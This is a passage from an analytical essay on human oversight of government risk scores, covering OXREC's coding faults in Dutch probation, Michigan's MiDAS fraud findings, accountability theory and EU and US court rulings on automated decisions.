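Officials had reasons not to depart from the score. Human Rights Watch found that the app scored officials on how they carried out their tasks and let their superiors monitor them. Ramzy and Buckley's *"Absolutely No Mercy"* (New York Times, 2019), based on a separate leak, reported that the Communist Party opened more than 12,000 investigations in 2017 into members in Xinjiang for failings in the "fight against separatism". Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in the south of the region, ordered the release of more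 than 7,000 camp inmates without permission. The party removed and prosecuted him, and had officials across Xinjiang read his confession.

None of these documents shows how free an individual official was to reject a particular name. The bulletin gives only totals, and the 67% figure, like any agreement rate, does not separate deference from independent agreement. Some officials presumably believed in the campaign and would have detained the same people without a list. Wang's offence was releasing people already in the camps, not clearing someone the platform had flagged. The documents also come from the most intense period of the campaign, and China's government called the leaked bulletins fabricated and described the camps as vocational training. Still, knowing about men like Wang was enough to discourage an official from being lenient with a neighbour, even without knowing the exact penalty.

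### Too few people to look

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that the department no longer had the staff or contract support to keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks what an AI system does. He said, "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wanted the AI tools to do the work and report back.

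Rojas was talking about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, mainly in networks and security. He did not mention scores on farmers or benefit claimants. He also set conditions, including minimal privileges for the agents and continuous monitoring. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection defended human checks. Rojas's remarks are one manager's opinion and don't show that the department has dropped human review of decisions about people. But his reasoning would apply fairly easily to such decisions, and other agencies have had staff cuts too.

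Staff cuts do more damage to review than their size suggests, because review is usually what gives way. Suppose an official has 30 minutes for each case. The interview, the data entry and the letter take 24 of them, and she cannot skip any of these. That leaves six minutes in which to wonder whether the score is right. In general:

minutes for review = (staff × working minutes per person / cases) − minutes for fixed tasks

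If the agency loses a tenth of its staff and the number of cases stays the same, the time per case falls by a tenth, but the time for review falls by half.

| Staff cut | Minutes per case | Minutes left for review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6 |
| 10% | 27 | 3 |
| 20% | 24 | 0 |

After a cut of a fifth, the override button would still work and the manual would still encourage officials to use their judgement, but officials would nearly stop overriding the score. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate might conclude that the model had improved.

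Whether review is practical depends on the number of cases and what is at stake. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 43,500 OXREC scores that Dutch probation officers used in a year would take about 10,900 hours, or roughly seven full-time jobs nationwide. That seems a modest amount of work for advice that may influence a prison sentence. An agency could not do this for every household on benefits and would have to choose which cases to review, as New York's child welfare agency does with its few hundred extra reviews a month. Rojas's word "untenable" makes most sense for large numbers of small, reversible actions.

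### What each method takes away

The Australian ban removes one part of effective control, the ability to depart from a result. Assessors can still doubt a result almost as well as before, since they have met the person, and many of them say openly that the results are wrong. They can also correct an answer, but not the equations, which belong to the department. The department has also lost the record of overrides that might have helped it find errors in the equations.

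In Xinjiang, the app let officials record an innocent explanation, so they could formally depart from the list. But fear affects what they are willing to report. If officials keep their doubts to themselves, the central authorities receive mostly confirmations, which make their lists look accurate. Of the three methods, fear probably makes errors hardest to correct. Australia's ban led to questions from senators, an Ombudsman's inquiry and a thousand requests for review within a year, because people were not afraid to complain about it.

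An official who lacks time never examines the score, so she has no doubts about it and nothing to override or report. Lack of time is also the hardest of the three to prove, because there is no prohibition to quote and no punished colleague to point to. A new legal right to override would not fix it. If the Australian bill became law without more assessors being hired, assessors would have the power to correct a level, but with 106,000 people waiting, they would be under pressure not to stop and use it.

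## How responsibility spreads from vendor to local user

In Australia, the delegate who signs a decision about an older person's care has no power to change the level that an algorithm assigns. A family that objects still knows where to complain, because one department wrote both the algorithm and the ban on overriding it. Many risk scores involve more parties, and if a score is wrong, the vendor, the agency, the integrator and the local user may each have a fair reason to say that the mistake happened elsewhere.

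### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected putting all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the mistake. He also rejected putting it on the organisation as a whole, because then nobody in particular has to do anything differently. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's action, or failure to act, contributed to the outcome, and if so, whether she had a good excuse, such as compulsion or ignorance she could not have avoided.

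Thompson also examined excuses that officials commonly give, including "I only gave advice". He did not accept that advisers escape responsibility because someone else makes the final decision. This matters for risk scores because almost everyone who handles one describes it as advice.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and added three more obstacles to accountability. Programmers regard bugs as inevitable, so no particular bug seems to be anyone's fault. People blame the computer, as if it had made the decision. Software companies keep ownership of their programs but refuse liability for the damage the programs cause. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software helped cause massive overdoses in several patients in the 1980s, some of them fatal.

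In a large program, somebody will eventually type a wrong number, as happened when someone entered OXREC's drug weight as 0.512 instead of 0.571. Because such errors are bound to happen, there is good reason to look for them, and this one did not have to stay in place for seven years.

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended the argument to systems assembled from several organisations' products. Each organisation depends on the others' work but can see only part of the chain. Cobbe and her colleagues call the limit of its view the "accountability horizon", and an organisation cannot explain, or promise to fix, what lies beyond it. The housing authority in Washington, D.C., for example, can see the tenant reports it buys from RentGrow but not the process that produces them.

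### What each actor knows and can change

The usual division of work looks roughly like this, although one organisation may play several of the parts.

| Actor | What it knows | What it can change | What it formally answers for | Its reason for pointing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the formula was made and how it did in tests | Factors and weights | What the contract promises | The formula was sound, and others installed and used it |
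| Ministry or national agency | The policy aim, the contract and, if it collects them, national results | Thresholds, the contract, and whether to use the score at all | Lawful decisions, and an account to parliament | Experts validated the score, and officials judge each case |
| Integrator | The code and the specification | The code, the screen and the tests | Software that matches the specification | It built what the agency ordered and accepted |
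| Local user | The person and the case | One case, if overriding is allowed | The decision or advice that carries her name | She could not see how the score was reached |

All four reasons can be true at once. Only the local user meets the person being scored, and she has the least power over the score. The vendor can change every weight but may never see a case after the sale.

Nobody in the column on formal duties is responsible for comparing the finished software with the vendor's formula. The vendor answers for the formula and the integrator for the specification. If whoever wrote the specification copied the formula wrongly, both can still have done what they promised. The agency has to assign the comparison to a named person, because otherwise nobody has a reason to assume it is their job.

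Having several people who could check a score does not help much if each relies on the others. Suppose someone who believed she was the only check would have a 50% chance of finding a fault. Four people who each assume that the other three are checking might look so briefly that each has only a 15% chance. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − 0.15)^4 ≈ 48%

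On these numbers, four casual checks are slightly worse than one careful check. The percentages are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that the checks are independent. If all four checkers rely on the same validation study, the chance of catching an error is lower than calculated.

### Blame at the nearest desk

The local user is also the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

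One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut and acted accordingly, and much of the blame fell on them. A Dutch probation officer who saw "low" on her screen was in a similar position. She could tell from the category that the software had produced a result, but not whether the result was right.

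Override rules can make the local user's position worse. An officer who departs from a score has to write down why. If she rates a man "low" against the score's advice and he then attacks someone, a reviewer will find her name and her explanation, whereas if she had followed a score of "low", the reviewer would find a form she had filled in correctly. This gives an official who cares about her career a reason to follow the score, as the Polish job centre clerks apparently noticed.

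Local users can also be blamed for mistakes that result from work the integrator left undone. The manuals for STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, the three Dutch scores for sexual offences, require a combined score when an officer uses more than one of them. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the probation software does not calculate it. The officer has to start from the STATIC-99R category and move it up or down according to the other results, following instructions in manuals that total more than 560 pages. The inspectorate saw a risk that officers would combine the scores wrongly. Anyone who later read such a file would see an officer's mistake, although a few lines of code would have prevented it.

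The Dutch government, however, did not blame officers for OXREC. The Ministry of Justice and Security wrote that the probation organisations wanted responsible use of the tool partly so that officers would not have to defend using it. A government that sees the danger can avoid the tendency Elish described.

### Who answered for OXREC

The Dutch case is a good test of these theories because the faults are known to the third decimal place, though it is less clear who introduced them. The inspectorate attributes them to the probation organisations' "own software implementation". Its inspectors read the source code, the functional design and the version history, and interviewed IT staff. This suggests that an internal team was the integrator, but hired programmers working on the agency's software may have introduced the faults. The published findings name neither a programmer nor a contractor.

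The Oxford researchers have a good defence for the swapped formulas and the wrong drug weight, because their published formula had neither fault. Their defence is weaker for the two missing inputs, because they also worked on the Dutch version. They carried out the Dutch test, which Fazel, Wolf and colleagues published as *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, and, according to the inspectorate, supplied the figure used in place of each person's migration background.

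These stand-in values suit a test on a whole population, but the organisations had commissioned the test because they were about to use the tool on individuals. The researchers presumably knew this, so they share some responsibility for a version that treated everyone with psychosis as if they did not have it. The organisations also share it, because they chose to use that version and never asked for a retrained one.

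The inspectorate directs little of its criticism at Oxford. It says it makes no judgement on the scientific quality of the tools, and it addresses its recommendations to the boards of the three probation organisations. It concludes that the organisations lacked adequate direction over their algorithms. Staff gave ad hoc advice on the tools, and the directors made the final decisions.

The accountability horizon theory does not explain this failure very well. Oxford may not have been able to see the Dutch code, and officers could not see the weights. But the organisations had both the published formula and their own software. They could have found the faults by comparing the two, but it was nobody's job to do so.

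In 2020, after criticism that the neighbourhood score in the risk tool OXREC could stand in for ethnicity, the minister for legal protection defended the tool in written answers to parliament, *antwoord op vragen over twijfels bij het gebruik van een bepaald risicotaxatie*. The minister wrote that research had found OXREC's accuracy to be within the range expected of such instruments, and that it predicted no worse than others. The minister also referred members of parliament to an article by the probation service, co-written by Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers. The developers had tested their own formula, the organisations using it relied on that test, and the minister relied on both the test and the organisations.

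The reactions in 2026 followed the last column of the table fairly closely. Speaking for all three organisations, Jessica Westerik, a director of the largest, called the findings confronting and valuable, the Dutch news agency ANP reported in *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. On television she said she could not rule out that the tool had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought the likelihood "very low", according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). She may be right, but no one had studied the question, so she had little basis for her estimate.

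The organisations' main defence was that OXREC only supports the officer. In the Algorithm Register, they promise that there is "always meaningful human intervention" and that the professional makes the final choice. A spokeswoman for the Council for the Judiciary, which represents the courts, made a similar point about the officers' advice, saying in ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering* that judges certainly do not base their decisions on it alone.

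It is true that the formula supports the officer, the officer advises the judge, and the judge considers the advice along with everything else. But if supporting and advising carry no responsibility, then no one was responsible for the consequences of a tool that officers used more than 43,500 times a year. Thompson more sensibly holds that people who give advice expecting others to rely on it are responsible for its quality, though not for everything others do with it.

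The duty to explain all this fell to two state secretaries for justice. A.C.L. Rutte signed the government's response on 12 February 2026. By 4 March a successor, Claudia van Bruggen, was answering parliament's questions about a fault that had arisen in 2018. Ministers routinely answer for things that happened before their time. This works well enough for apologies, but it also means that the person who must explain a decision may never have met the people who made it.

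*Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (van Bruggen, 2026) reports that the inspectorate told both the ministry and the probation organisations about its provisional findings in mid-2025. The ministry therefore also knew for months that officers were using a faulty score. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend'* (van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary was asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier sentence because of an algorithm's estimate. She answered "No" and referred to the letter of 12 February. Her predecessor had written in that letter that nobody could reconstruct officers' past judgements, so "we cannot know" would have been a more accurate answer.

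Officials first described the officer's judgement as the safeguard against a wrong score. After the faults came to light, they cited it as the reason no one could trace the harm. Nobody blamed the officers by name, but their part in the process still protected everyone else from blame.

The organisations and the inspectorate also disagree about whether OXREC is an AI system under the EU's AI Act. The organisations maintain that it is not, because it does not keep learning during use, and so they had done nothing to prepare for the Act. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, find the inspectorate's reasoning convincing at first sight, but warn that the line between statistics and machine learning depends partly on which profession draws it. Until someone settles the question, the organisations can dispute which duties they have as well as who should have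 carried them out.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

No one in the Netherlands has shown that a particular person lost money or liberty because of OXREC. In Michigan, the people harmed and the amounts they lost could be identified, and claimants spent years in court trying to establish who had to pay.

The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Fast Enterprises built and configured the system, SAS supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. The agency was responsible for the decisions issued in its name. For almost two years it let the system find claimants guilty of fraud without an official looking at the case.

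MiDAS checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. One method spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, regardless of when the person had earned them. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits from week five, truthfully reporting no further earnings. Spread over the quarter, her wages come to $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden $400 in every week of her claim.

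The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. Someone who did not answer within ten days could be found by default to have committed fraud. The penalty was up to four times the benefits in question, on top of repaying them. A person who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its findings, and the results were embarrassing. Robert Charette gives the figures in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2018).

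| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 accusations, or 70% of those made, were wrong. The lower rate in the second row suggests that officials caught some mistakes, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Even when officials had handled a file, the finding was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Where the computer decided alone, no local user could take the blame, and the accused claimants bore the consequences.

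Claimants sought compensation in two ways. One was a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, against the contractors and individual agency officials for violating their constitutional rights. In 2019 an appeals court refused to give the officials immunity at that stage from the claim that they had taken people's property without fair notice or a hearing, but it dismissed some of the other constitutional claims against them.

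Suing a contractor in this way is hard because the US Constitution mainly restrains governments, so claimants have to show that a private company was in effect acting for the state. They also have to link that company's own work to their losses. A company that supplied one component can dispute both points. It can say that the agency set the rules, that another firm configured the system, or that its component had nothing to do with this woman's case. One would expect these arguments from the problem of many hands, and a court cannot simply dismiss them, because some may be correct.

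The other route, suing the state agency itself, was shorter in theory. Claimants did this in Michigan's own courts in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015. They did not need to find out which company had written which rule, because the agency itself had taken the money. The state argued that they had filed too late, but Michigan's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2019, holding that the filing period began when the state took a person's property. In July 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

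So the public paid, presumably including some of the people MiDAS had accused. If one judge had voted the other way in 2022, the claimants might have had no right to damages from the state.

### Contracts and the final bill

A state that has paid its citizens can try to recover the money from its contractors. Whether it succeeds depends largely on the clauses in their contracts. A liability cap limits how much the vendor can owe the agency, for example to the price of the contract. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's costs if an outsider sues. A disclaimer states that the vendor does not promise the software is suitable for a particular purpose.

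These clauses bind only the parties who sign them. A claimant in Michigan had signed nothing and could sue anyone the law allowed. But the clauses determine who ultimately bears the loss, and therefore who has a reason to look for faults beforehand.

Suppose a new fraud score has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would cause $20 million of harm, and a thorough test that would find it costs $300,000. The expected harm is $1 million, so the test is well worth its price. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at $2 million, the vendor expects to lose only $100,000 by skipping the test. The cap would have to exceed $6 million to give the vendor a financial reason to pay for the test.

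| Liability cap | Vendor's expected loss without a test | Does the $300,000 test pay for the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $100,000 | No |
| $6 million | $300,000 | Breaks even |
| None | $1 million | Yes |

A vendor also cares about its reputation and the next contract, so its incentive is stronger than the table implies. Caps are also useful because without them vendors would charge more, and a university or small firm might not be able to offer a score at all. An agency can accept the cap and protect itself by paying for the test as a separate item and naming who must carry it out. It makes little sense to accept the cap and assume that the vendor will test as if there were none.

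A vendor's indemnity may cover claims only when its software fails to match the specification. If the agency specified that the system should spread earnings evenly over a quarter, software that does so meets the specification, and the indemnity doesn't cover the resulting harm. If the agency instead promises to cover claims against the vendor, the vendor has even less to lose.

The inspectorate does not list contracts among the materials it used, so it is unclear what, if anything, Oxford promised the Dutch probation organisations. The Algorithm Register repeats a warning from the developer that the questionnaire on the developer's public website is for information and not for professional use, but the warning does not concern the version in the officers' software. It is still a mild example of what Nissenbaum meant by ownership without liability, although here the Oxford researchers published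 their formula for anyone to check.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Many writers on this subject use the term "responsibility gap", which goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns its own rules, no human may have enough control over its behaviour to deserve the blame. OXREC and MiDAS are poor examples of this, because OXREC's weights had not changed since the organisations installed them, and people had chosen or approved the rules MiDAS used to accuse claimants. If there is a gap in these cases, it comes from how people organised the work.

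Daniel Tigard denies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that takes several forms. We can ask people for their reasons, judge the attitudes behind their actions, or impose sanctions on them, and when one of these makes no sense, another usually does. Others argue that sharing responsibility does not reduce it. Robert Nozick remarked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that responsibility is not like a bucket, which holds less for one person after another has taken some. If two men push a car off a cliff, each is fully guilty.

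Lawyers can make the simpler objection that a public body remains answerable for its decisions however many contractors it hires. *Bauserman* supports this, because the state could not escape the claim by blaming the companies and had to pay for what it had done in its own name.

These are strong arguments, and they seem right about blame. In the case of OXREC, someone swapped the formulas, the organisations failed to test the software, their directors put nobody in charge of it, and the ministry let its use continue after hearing of the faults. Each is no less to blame because the others are too. But each may make less effort beforehand when responsibility is shared, as in the example of the four casual checks, and a theory about who deserves blame afterwards does not address that.

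Officials can have a duty to explain without having the information to do so. Goldsmith and Yang summarise the traditional definition of accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's actions to someone with the power to question and evaluate them. On paper, the Netherlands met this standard well, because a state secretary answered parliament's questions within three weeks. But she could not say what effect the errors had had on anyone. Similarly, an officer who had to explain a score to a suspect before 2026 could not have told him which answers had raised it.

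Repair also depends on what people recorded. Michigan's agency could review its findings because each one concerned a named person and a sum of money that the state could return. The Dutch organisations corrected the swapped formulas and applied to the ministry for money to improve how they manage algorithms. Those steps repair the tool, but nobody has offered anything to the people it scored, because the government says it cannot know whether the faults changed any advice. A man who spent extra months in prison because of a wrong "high" score would have a serious claim, but he has no way to find out that this happened to him.

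The claim that there is no responsibility gap is least convincing when it comes to correcting a score that is still in use. Legal responsibility works mostly after the event, and in Michigan it took seven years to get from the first claim to the settlement. Over the summer of 2025, the boards and the ministry had been told that OXREC was faulty, and they had the authority to stop it. A probation officer who wrote a report that August could disagree with the result, but she could not keep it out of her report because the software inserted the percentages automatically. She was still responsible for the advice, and the report went to the judge under her name.

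## How people challenge a score in court

A suspect in the Netherlands who thought his OXREC score was wrong could in theory have challenged it in court. He would have known about the score because it was in the probation report, but he would have needed to learn how the software had calculated it, show that it contained an error, and find a court or authority able to correct it. Before the inspectors read the code in 2025, he had no realistic way of showing the error.

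In the best-known cases, claimants have usually obtained one or two of these four things. Compensation is separate, since a state can pay damages, as Michigan did over MiDAS, without changing the model.

### Finding out that there was a score

A family in New York that gets extra attention because of a score cannot challenge the score if nobody tells them about it. Another option is to challenge the whole system, as Dutch civil society organisations did with SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). The Dutch government used SyRI to detect fraud in social benefits, allowances and taxes by linking records from different agencies and flagging people for possible investigation. The government kept the risk model secret and did not have to tell people that they were in the risk register.

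On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges objected to how little anyone could check, not to fighting fraud itself. The organisations therefore did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person, which would have been very hard without access to the model.

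Parliament had not looked at the system closely either. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports that pilot projects ran for nearly ten years without a specific legal basis before a law passed in 2014 with no meaningful debate. Several legislators had trouble remembering their part in it when a newspaper later asked them.

The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis for everyone, which a successful appeal by one benefit claimant would not have done. But nobody learned from it how the model worked or whether the model had flagged them. The ruling also did not affect the tax authorities' childcare benefits model, which was a separate system.

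### A secret formula at a sentencing hearing

A Wisconsin judge received a report containing Eric Loomis's risk score before sentencing him to six years in prison. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker treats its method as a trade secret. Loomis knew about the score and could check the facts in his file, but he could not check how much each fact counted.

He argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because secrecy prevented defendants from challenging the scientific validity of COMPAS and because the tool took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both objections in 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

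The Wisconsin judges required any COMPAS score to come with written warnings that the method is proprietary, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it rates too many black offenders as high risk. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, adds that a judge may use the score to decide on diversion programmes or probation terms, but not to justify a longer or shorter sentence. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley called the tool "a poor fit" for that purpose. *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, in Urban Milwaukee, quotes her as writing that the court allowed the score "by circumscribing its use".

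These warnings are hard for a judge to use, because they give her a reason to doubt every COMPAS score equally but no way to tell whether the one in front of her is too high, too low or about right. She is also supposed to ignore the score when she sets the length of the sentence, but she has just read it, so she risks the anchoring bias that the Dutch inspectors warned about.

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the majority but would also require judges to explain on the record how they reasoned about the score. That would at least give a defendant something to appeal. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect due process at all.

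The ruling is easier to defend if the score plays only a small part in the decision, because a defendant loses little when a minor consideration is secret. But the defendant cannot find out how small that part was. Much of the later European case law also depends on how large a part the score played.

### Who has to explain a score

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A woman known in the case as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked to see her data and to have some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

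The dispute became Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It concerns Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions about people that no human takes. The article applies if three conditions hold:

- there is a decision
- automated processing alone produced it
- it has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way

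The court found the first condition met because it read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. The second was met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. For the third, the court relied on the German judges' finding that, in practice, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan "in almost all cases". So producing a score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

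Whether Article 22 applies can depend on which step counts as the decision. If it is the bank's refusal, an employee's signature may be enough to keep the case outside Article 22. The signature makes no difference if the decision is the score, because the score was produced before the employee became involved.

The court's main reason was that any other reading would leave a gap in legal protection. People subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, and the bank could not have provided it because it did not have it.

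Companies like SCHUFA face more than a duty to explain their scores, because Article 22 prohibits such scores unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, she has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and protects her rights. The German judges had serious doubts about the relevant German law, because it regulated how scores were used but not how they were produced.

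A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) objects that the court treated the score as a decision only because of a factual finding about how banks behave. That description is fair, and the ruling is awkward to apply because the same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another. But the alternative is worse, because a company could then avoid the rule by selling its score to somebody else who makes the final decision.

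### What counts as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract for 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good, and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her. This did not explain why she had been refused the contract.

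An Austrian court asked an expert what information a woman would need to challenge the score a company had given her. He said the company should disclose the data and formula it had used, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. He said it should also list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

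The EU court did not go that far. According to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the company must describe the procedure "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

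In the invented probation model, a man with an earlier conviction and no fixed address has a predicted risk of 38%, which is medium. The agency could tell him that with a fixed address the figure would have been 20%, making him low risk. If he does have an address, he now knows what to dispute. But if the software contains the mistyped weight, the figures become 27% and 20%, and the explanation is just as clear. Nothing in it would make him suspect a mistake, and he would have to check the figures against the correct formula to find it.

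The words "actually applied" may help with this kind of error. Until 2025, the Dutch probation organisations would have explained OXREC in good faith by describing the published formula, and they would have been wrong because the software swapped the two formulas. An agency can be sure its explanation is true only if somebody has compared the software with the formula. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one it had produced for the phone company.

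The EU court ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Loomis had no comparable procedure for reviewing secret information. The EU procedure resembles the confidential inspections that Bunnell proposed for the United States and has the same drawback for the official who uses the score.

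Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade body for financial service providers to make its members aware of the ruling. But Austrian courts have since limited who can use the right to an explanation. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, considered the case of a man who had asked a credit agency for an explanation in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019. A lower court had found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by instalments, and had ordered an explanation.

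The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this because the lower court had not established that any such decision had been made about him, and the possibility of one was not enough. The higher court had ruled the same way in December 2025 and May 2026.

This makes some sense, because the right concerns the reasoning behind a decision, and without a decision there is nothing to explain. But it is hard on claimants, who may want the explanation precisely because they don't know whether the score harmed them. Someone whose benefit an agency has stopped will have less trouble, because the agency normally has to send them a decision. If an agency only looks more closely at a family because of its score, the family's claim could easily fail.

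### When an agency usually follows the score

Both EU rulings concerned private companies, but Article 22 covers public bodies too. Agencies tend to describe their scores as decision support, much as SCHUFA did.

To apply the SCHUFA test to an agency, one has to begin with who produces the score. A company like RentGrow, which calculates results on its own computers and sells them, would be in SCHUFA's position if it worked in Europe. OXREC is different. Oxford designed the formula, but the probation organisations enter each person's details and their own software does the calculation. Article 22 applies to the processing of personal data, so its duties would fall on those organisations and not on Oxford. The ruling therefore moves duties to whoever calculates the score, who may not be the vendor. (Much of criminal justice also falls under a separate EU directive with its own limits on automated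 decisions, so for probation the GDPR rulings may be only a guide.)

The next question is how strongly officials draw on the score. The German finding was about what happened to people with an insufficient score, which an overall agreement rate can hide completely. For example, two hypothetical agencies might each handle 1,000 benefit claims with the help of a fraud score.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
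|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as high risk | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged claims that officials stop | 95 | 50 |
| Other claims that officials stop | 45 | 0 |
| Agreement with the score | 95% | 95% |

At agency A, nearly every flagged claimant loses her money, just as nearly every applicant with a low SCHUFA score was refused a loan. At agency B, half of the flagged claimants keep theirs. A lawyer who knew only the agreement rate could not tell which of these patterns applied to the agency she was suing. The 78% for OXREC has the same weakness, because it does not show how often officers kept a rating of "high".

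Even the 95% at agency A does not prove that officials rely on the score, since they might have stopped the same claims without it. The EU court did not have to deal with this, because the German judges had already found that the score normally determined the outcome. Someone challenging an agency in court may have to prove that officials relied on the score, and the evidence is in the agency's records.

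The effect on the person also has to be serious enough. The Dutch childcare benefits model seems a clear case, since a high score stopped a family's payments at once. A French score that leads only to an inspection is less clear, because an inspection can be unpleasant but leave the benefit unchanged. None of these rulings settles whether such an inspection is a "similarly significant" effect.

Austria has come closest to answering these questions for a public agency. Its employment service, the AMS, developed a system, AMAS, that sorted jobseekers into high, medium and low chances of finding work. The category affected what support they could get. The data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) overturned that judgment and sent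 the case back. It held that profiling is itself an automated decision if its result largely guides how the person is then treated.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the AMS, because its advisers had kept full authority over the decision, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives further reasons: advisers were trained to assess people's prospects themselves, always interviewed the jobseeker first, and had express permission from the AMS to correct a value they disagreed with.

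These reasons are mostly about what advisers were allowed to do, whereas the court in SCHUFA looked at what banks did. The two can differ widely. Polish job centre clerks, for example, were also allowed to change the result but hardly ever did. If formal authority were enough, an agency could satisfy Article 22 by running a training course and adding a paragraph to the manual. If practice is what matters, an agency that wants to keep its score outside Article 22 should record how often officials depart from the score and in which direction.

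If an agency loses on all these points, parliament can still authorise the score. Under the SCHUFA ruling, such a law must require suitable statistical methods and measures to keep the risk of error low. It must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. An agency that had not checked its software for seven years would struggle to claim that it met those terms.

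### Showing that a score is wrong

Even when a challenger knows that there was a score and roughly how the agency reached it, proving an error is difficult, because what a person does cannot refute a probability about him. If a man with a predicted risk of 38% never reoffends, he is one of the 62 in 100 who were expected not to. Bradley makes a related point in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, that COMPAS compares an offender with a group of similar people and does not predict what he in particular will do.

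A person challenging a risk score in court can show that the agency used a wrong fact about them. To show that the score's weights are wrong, they need the formula, and to show that its risk percentages are wrong in practice, they need the outcomes of hundreds or thousands of other people. An individual almost never has either. Some courts have responded by asking what the agency did to check the score.

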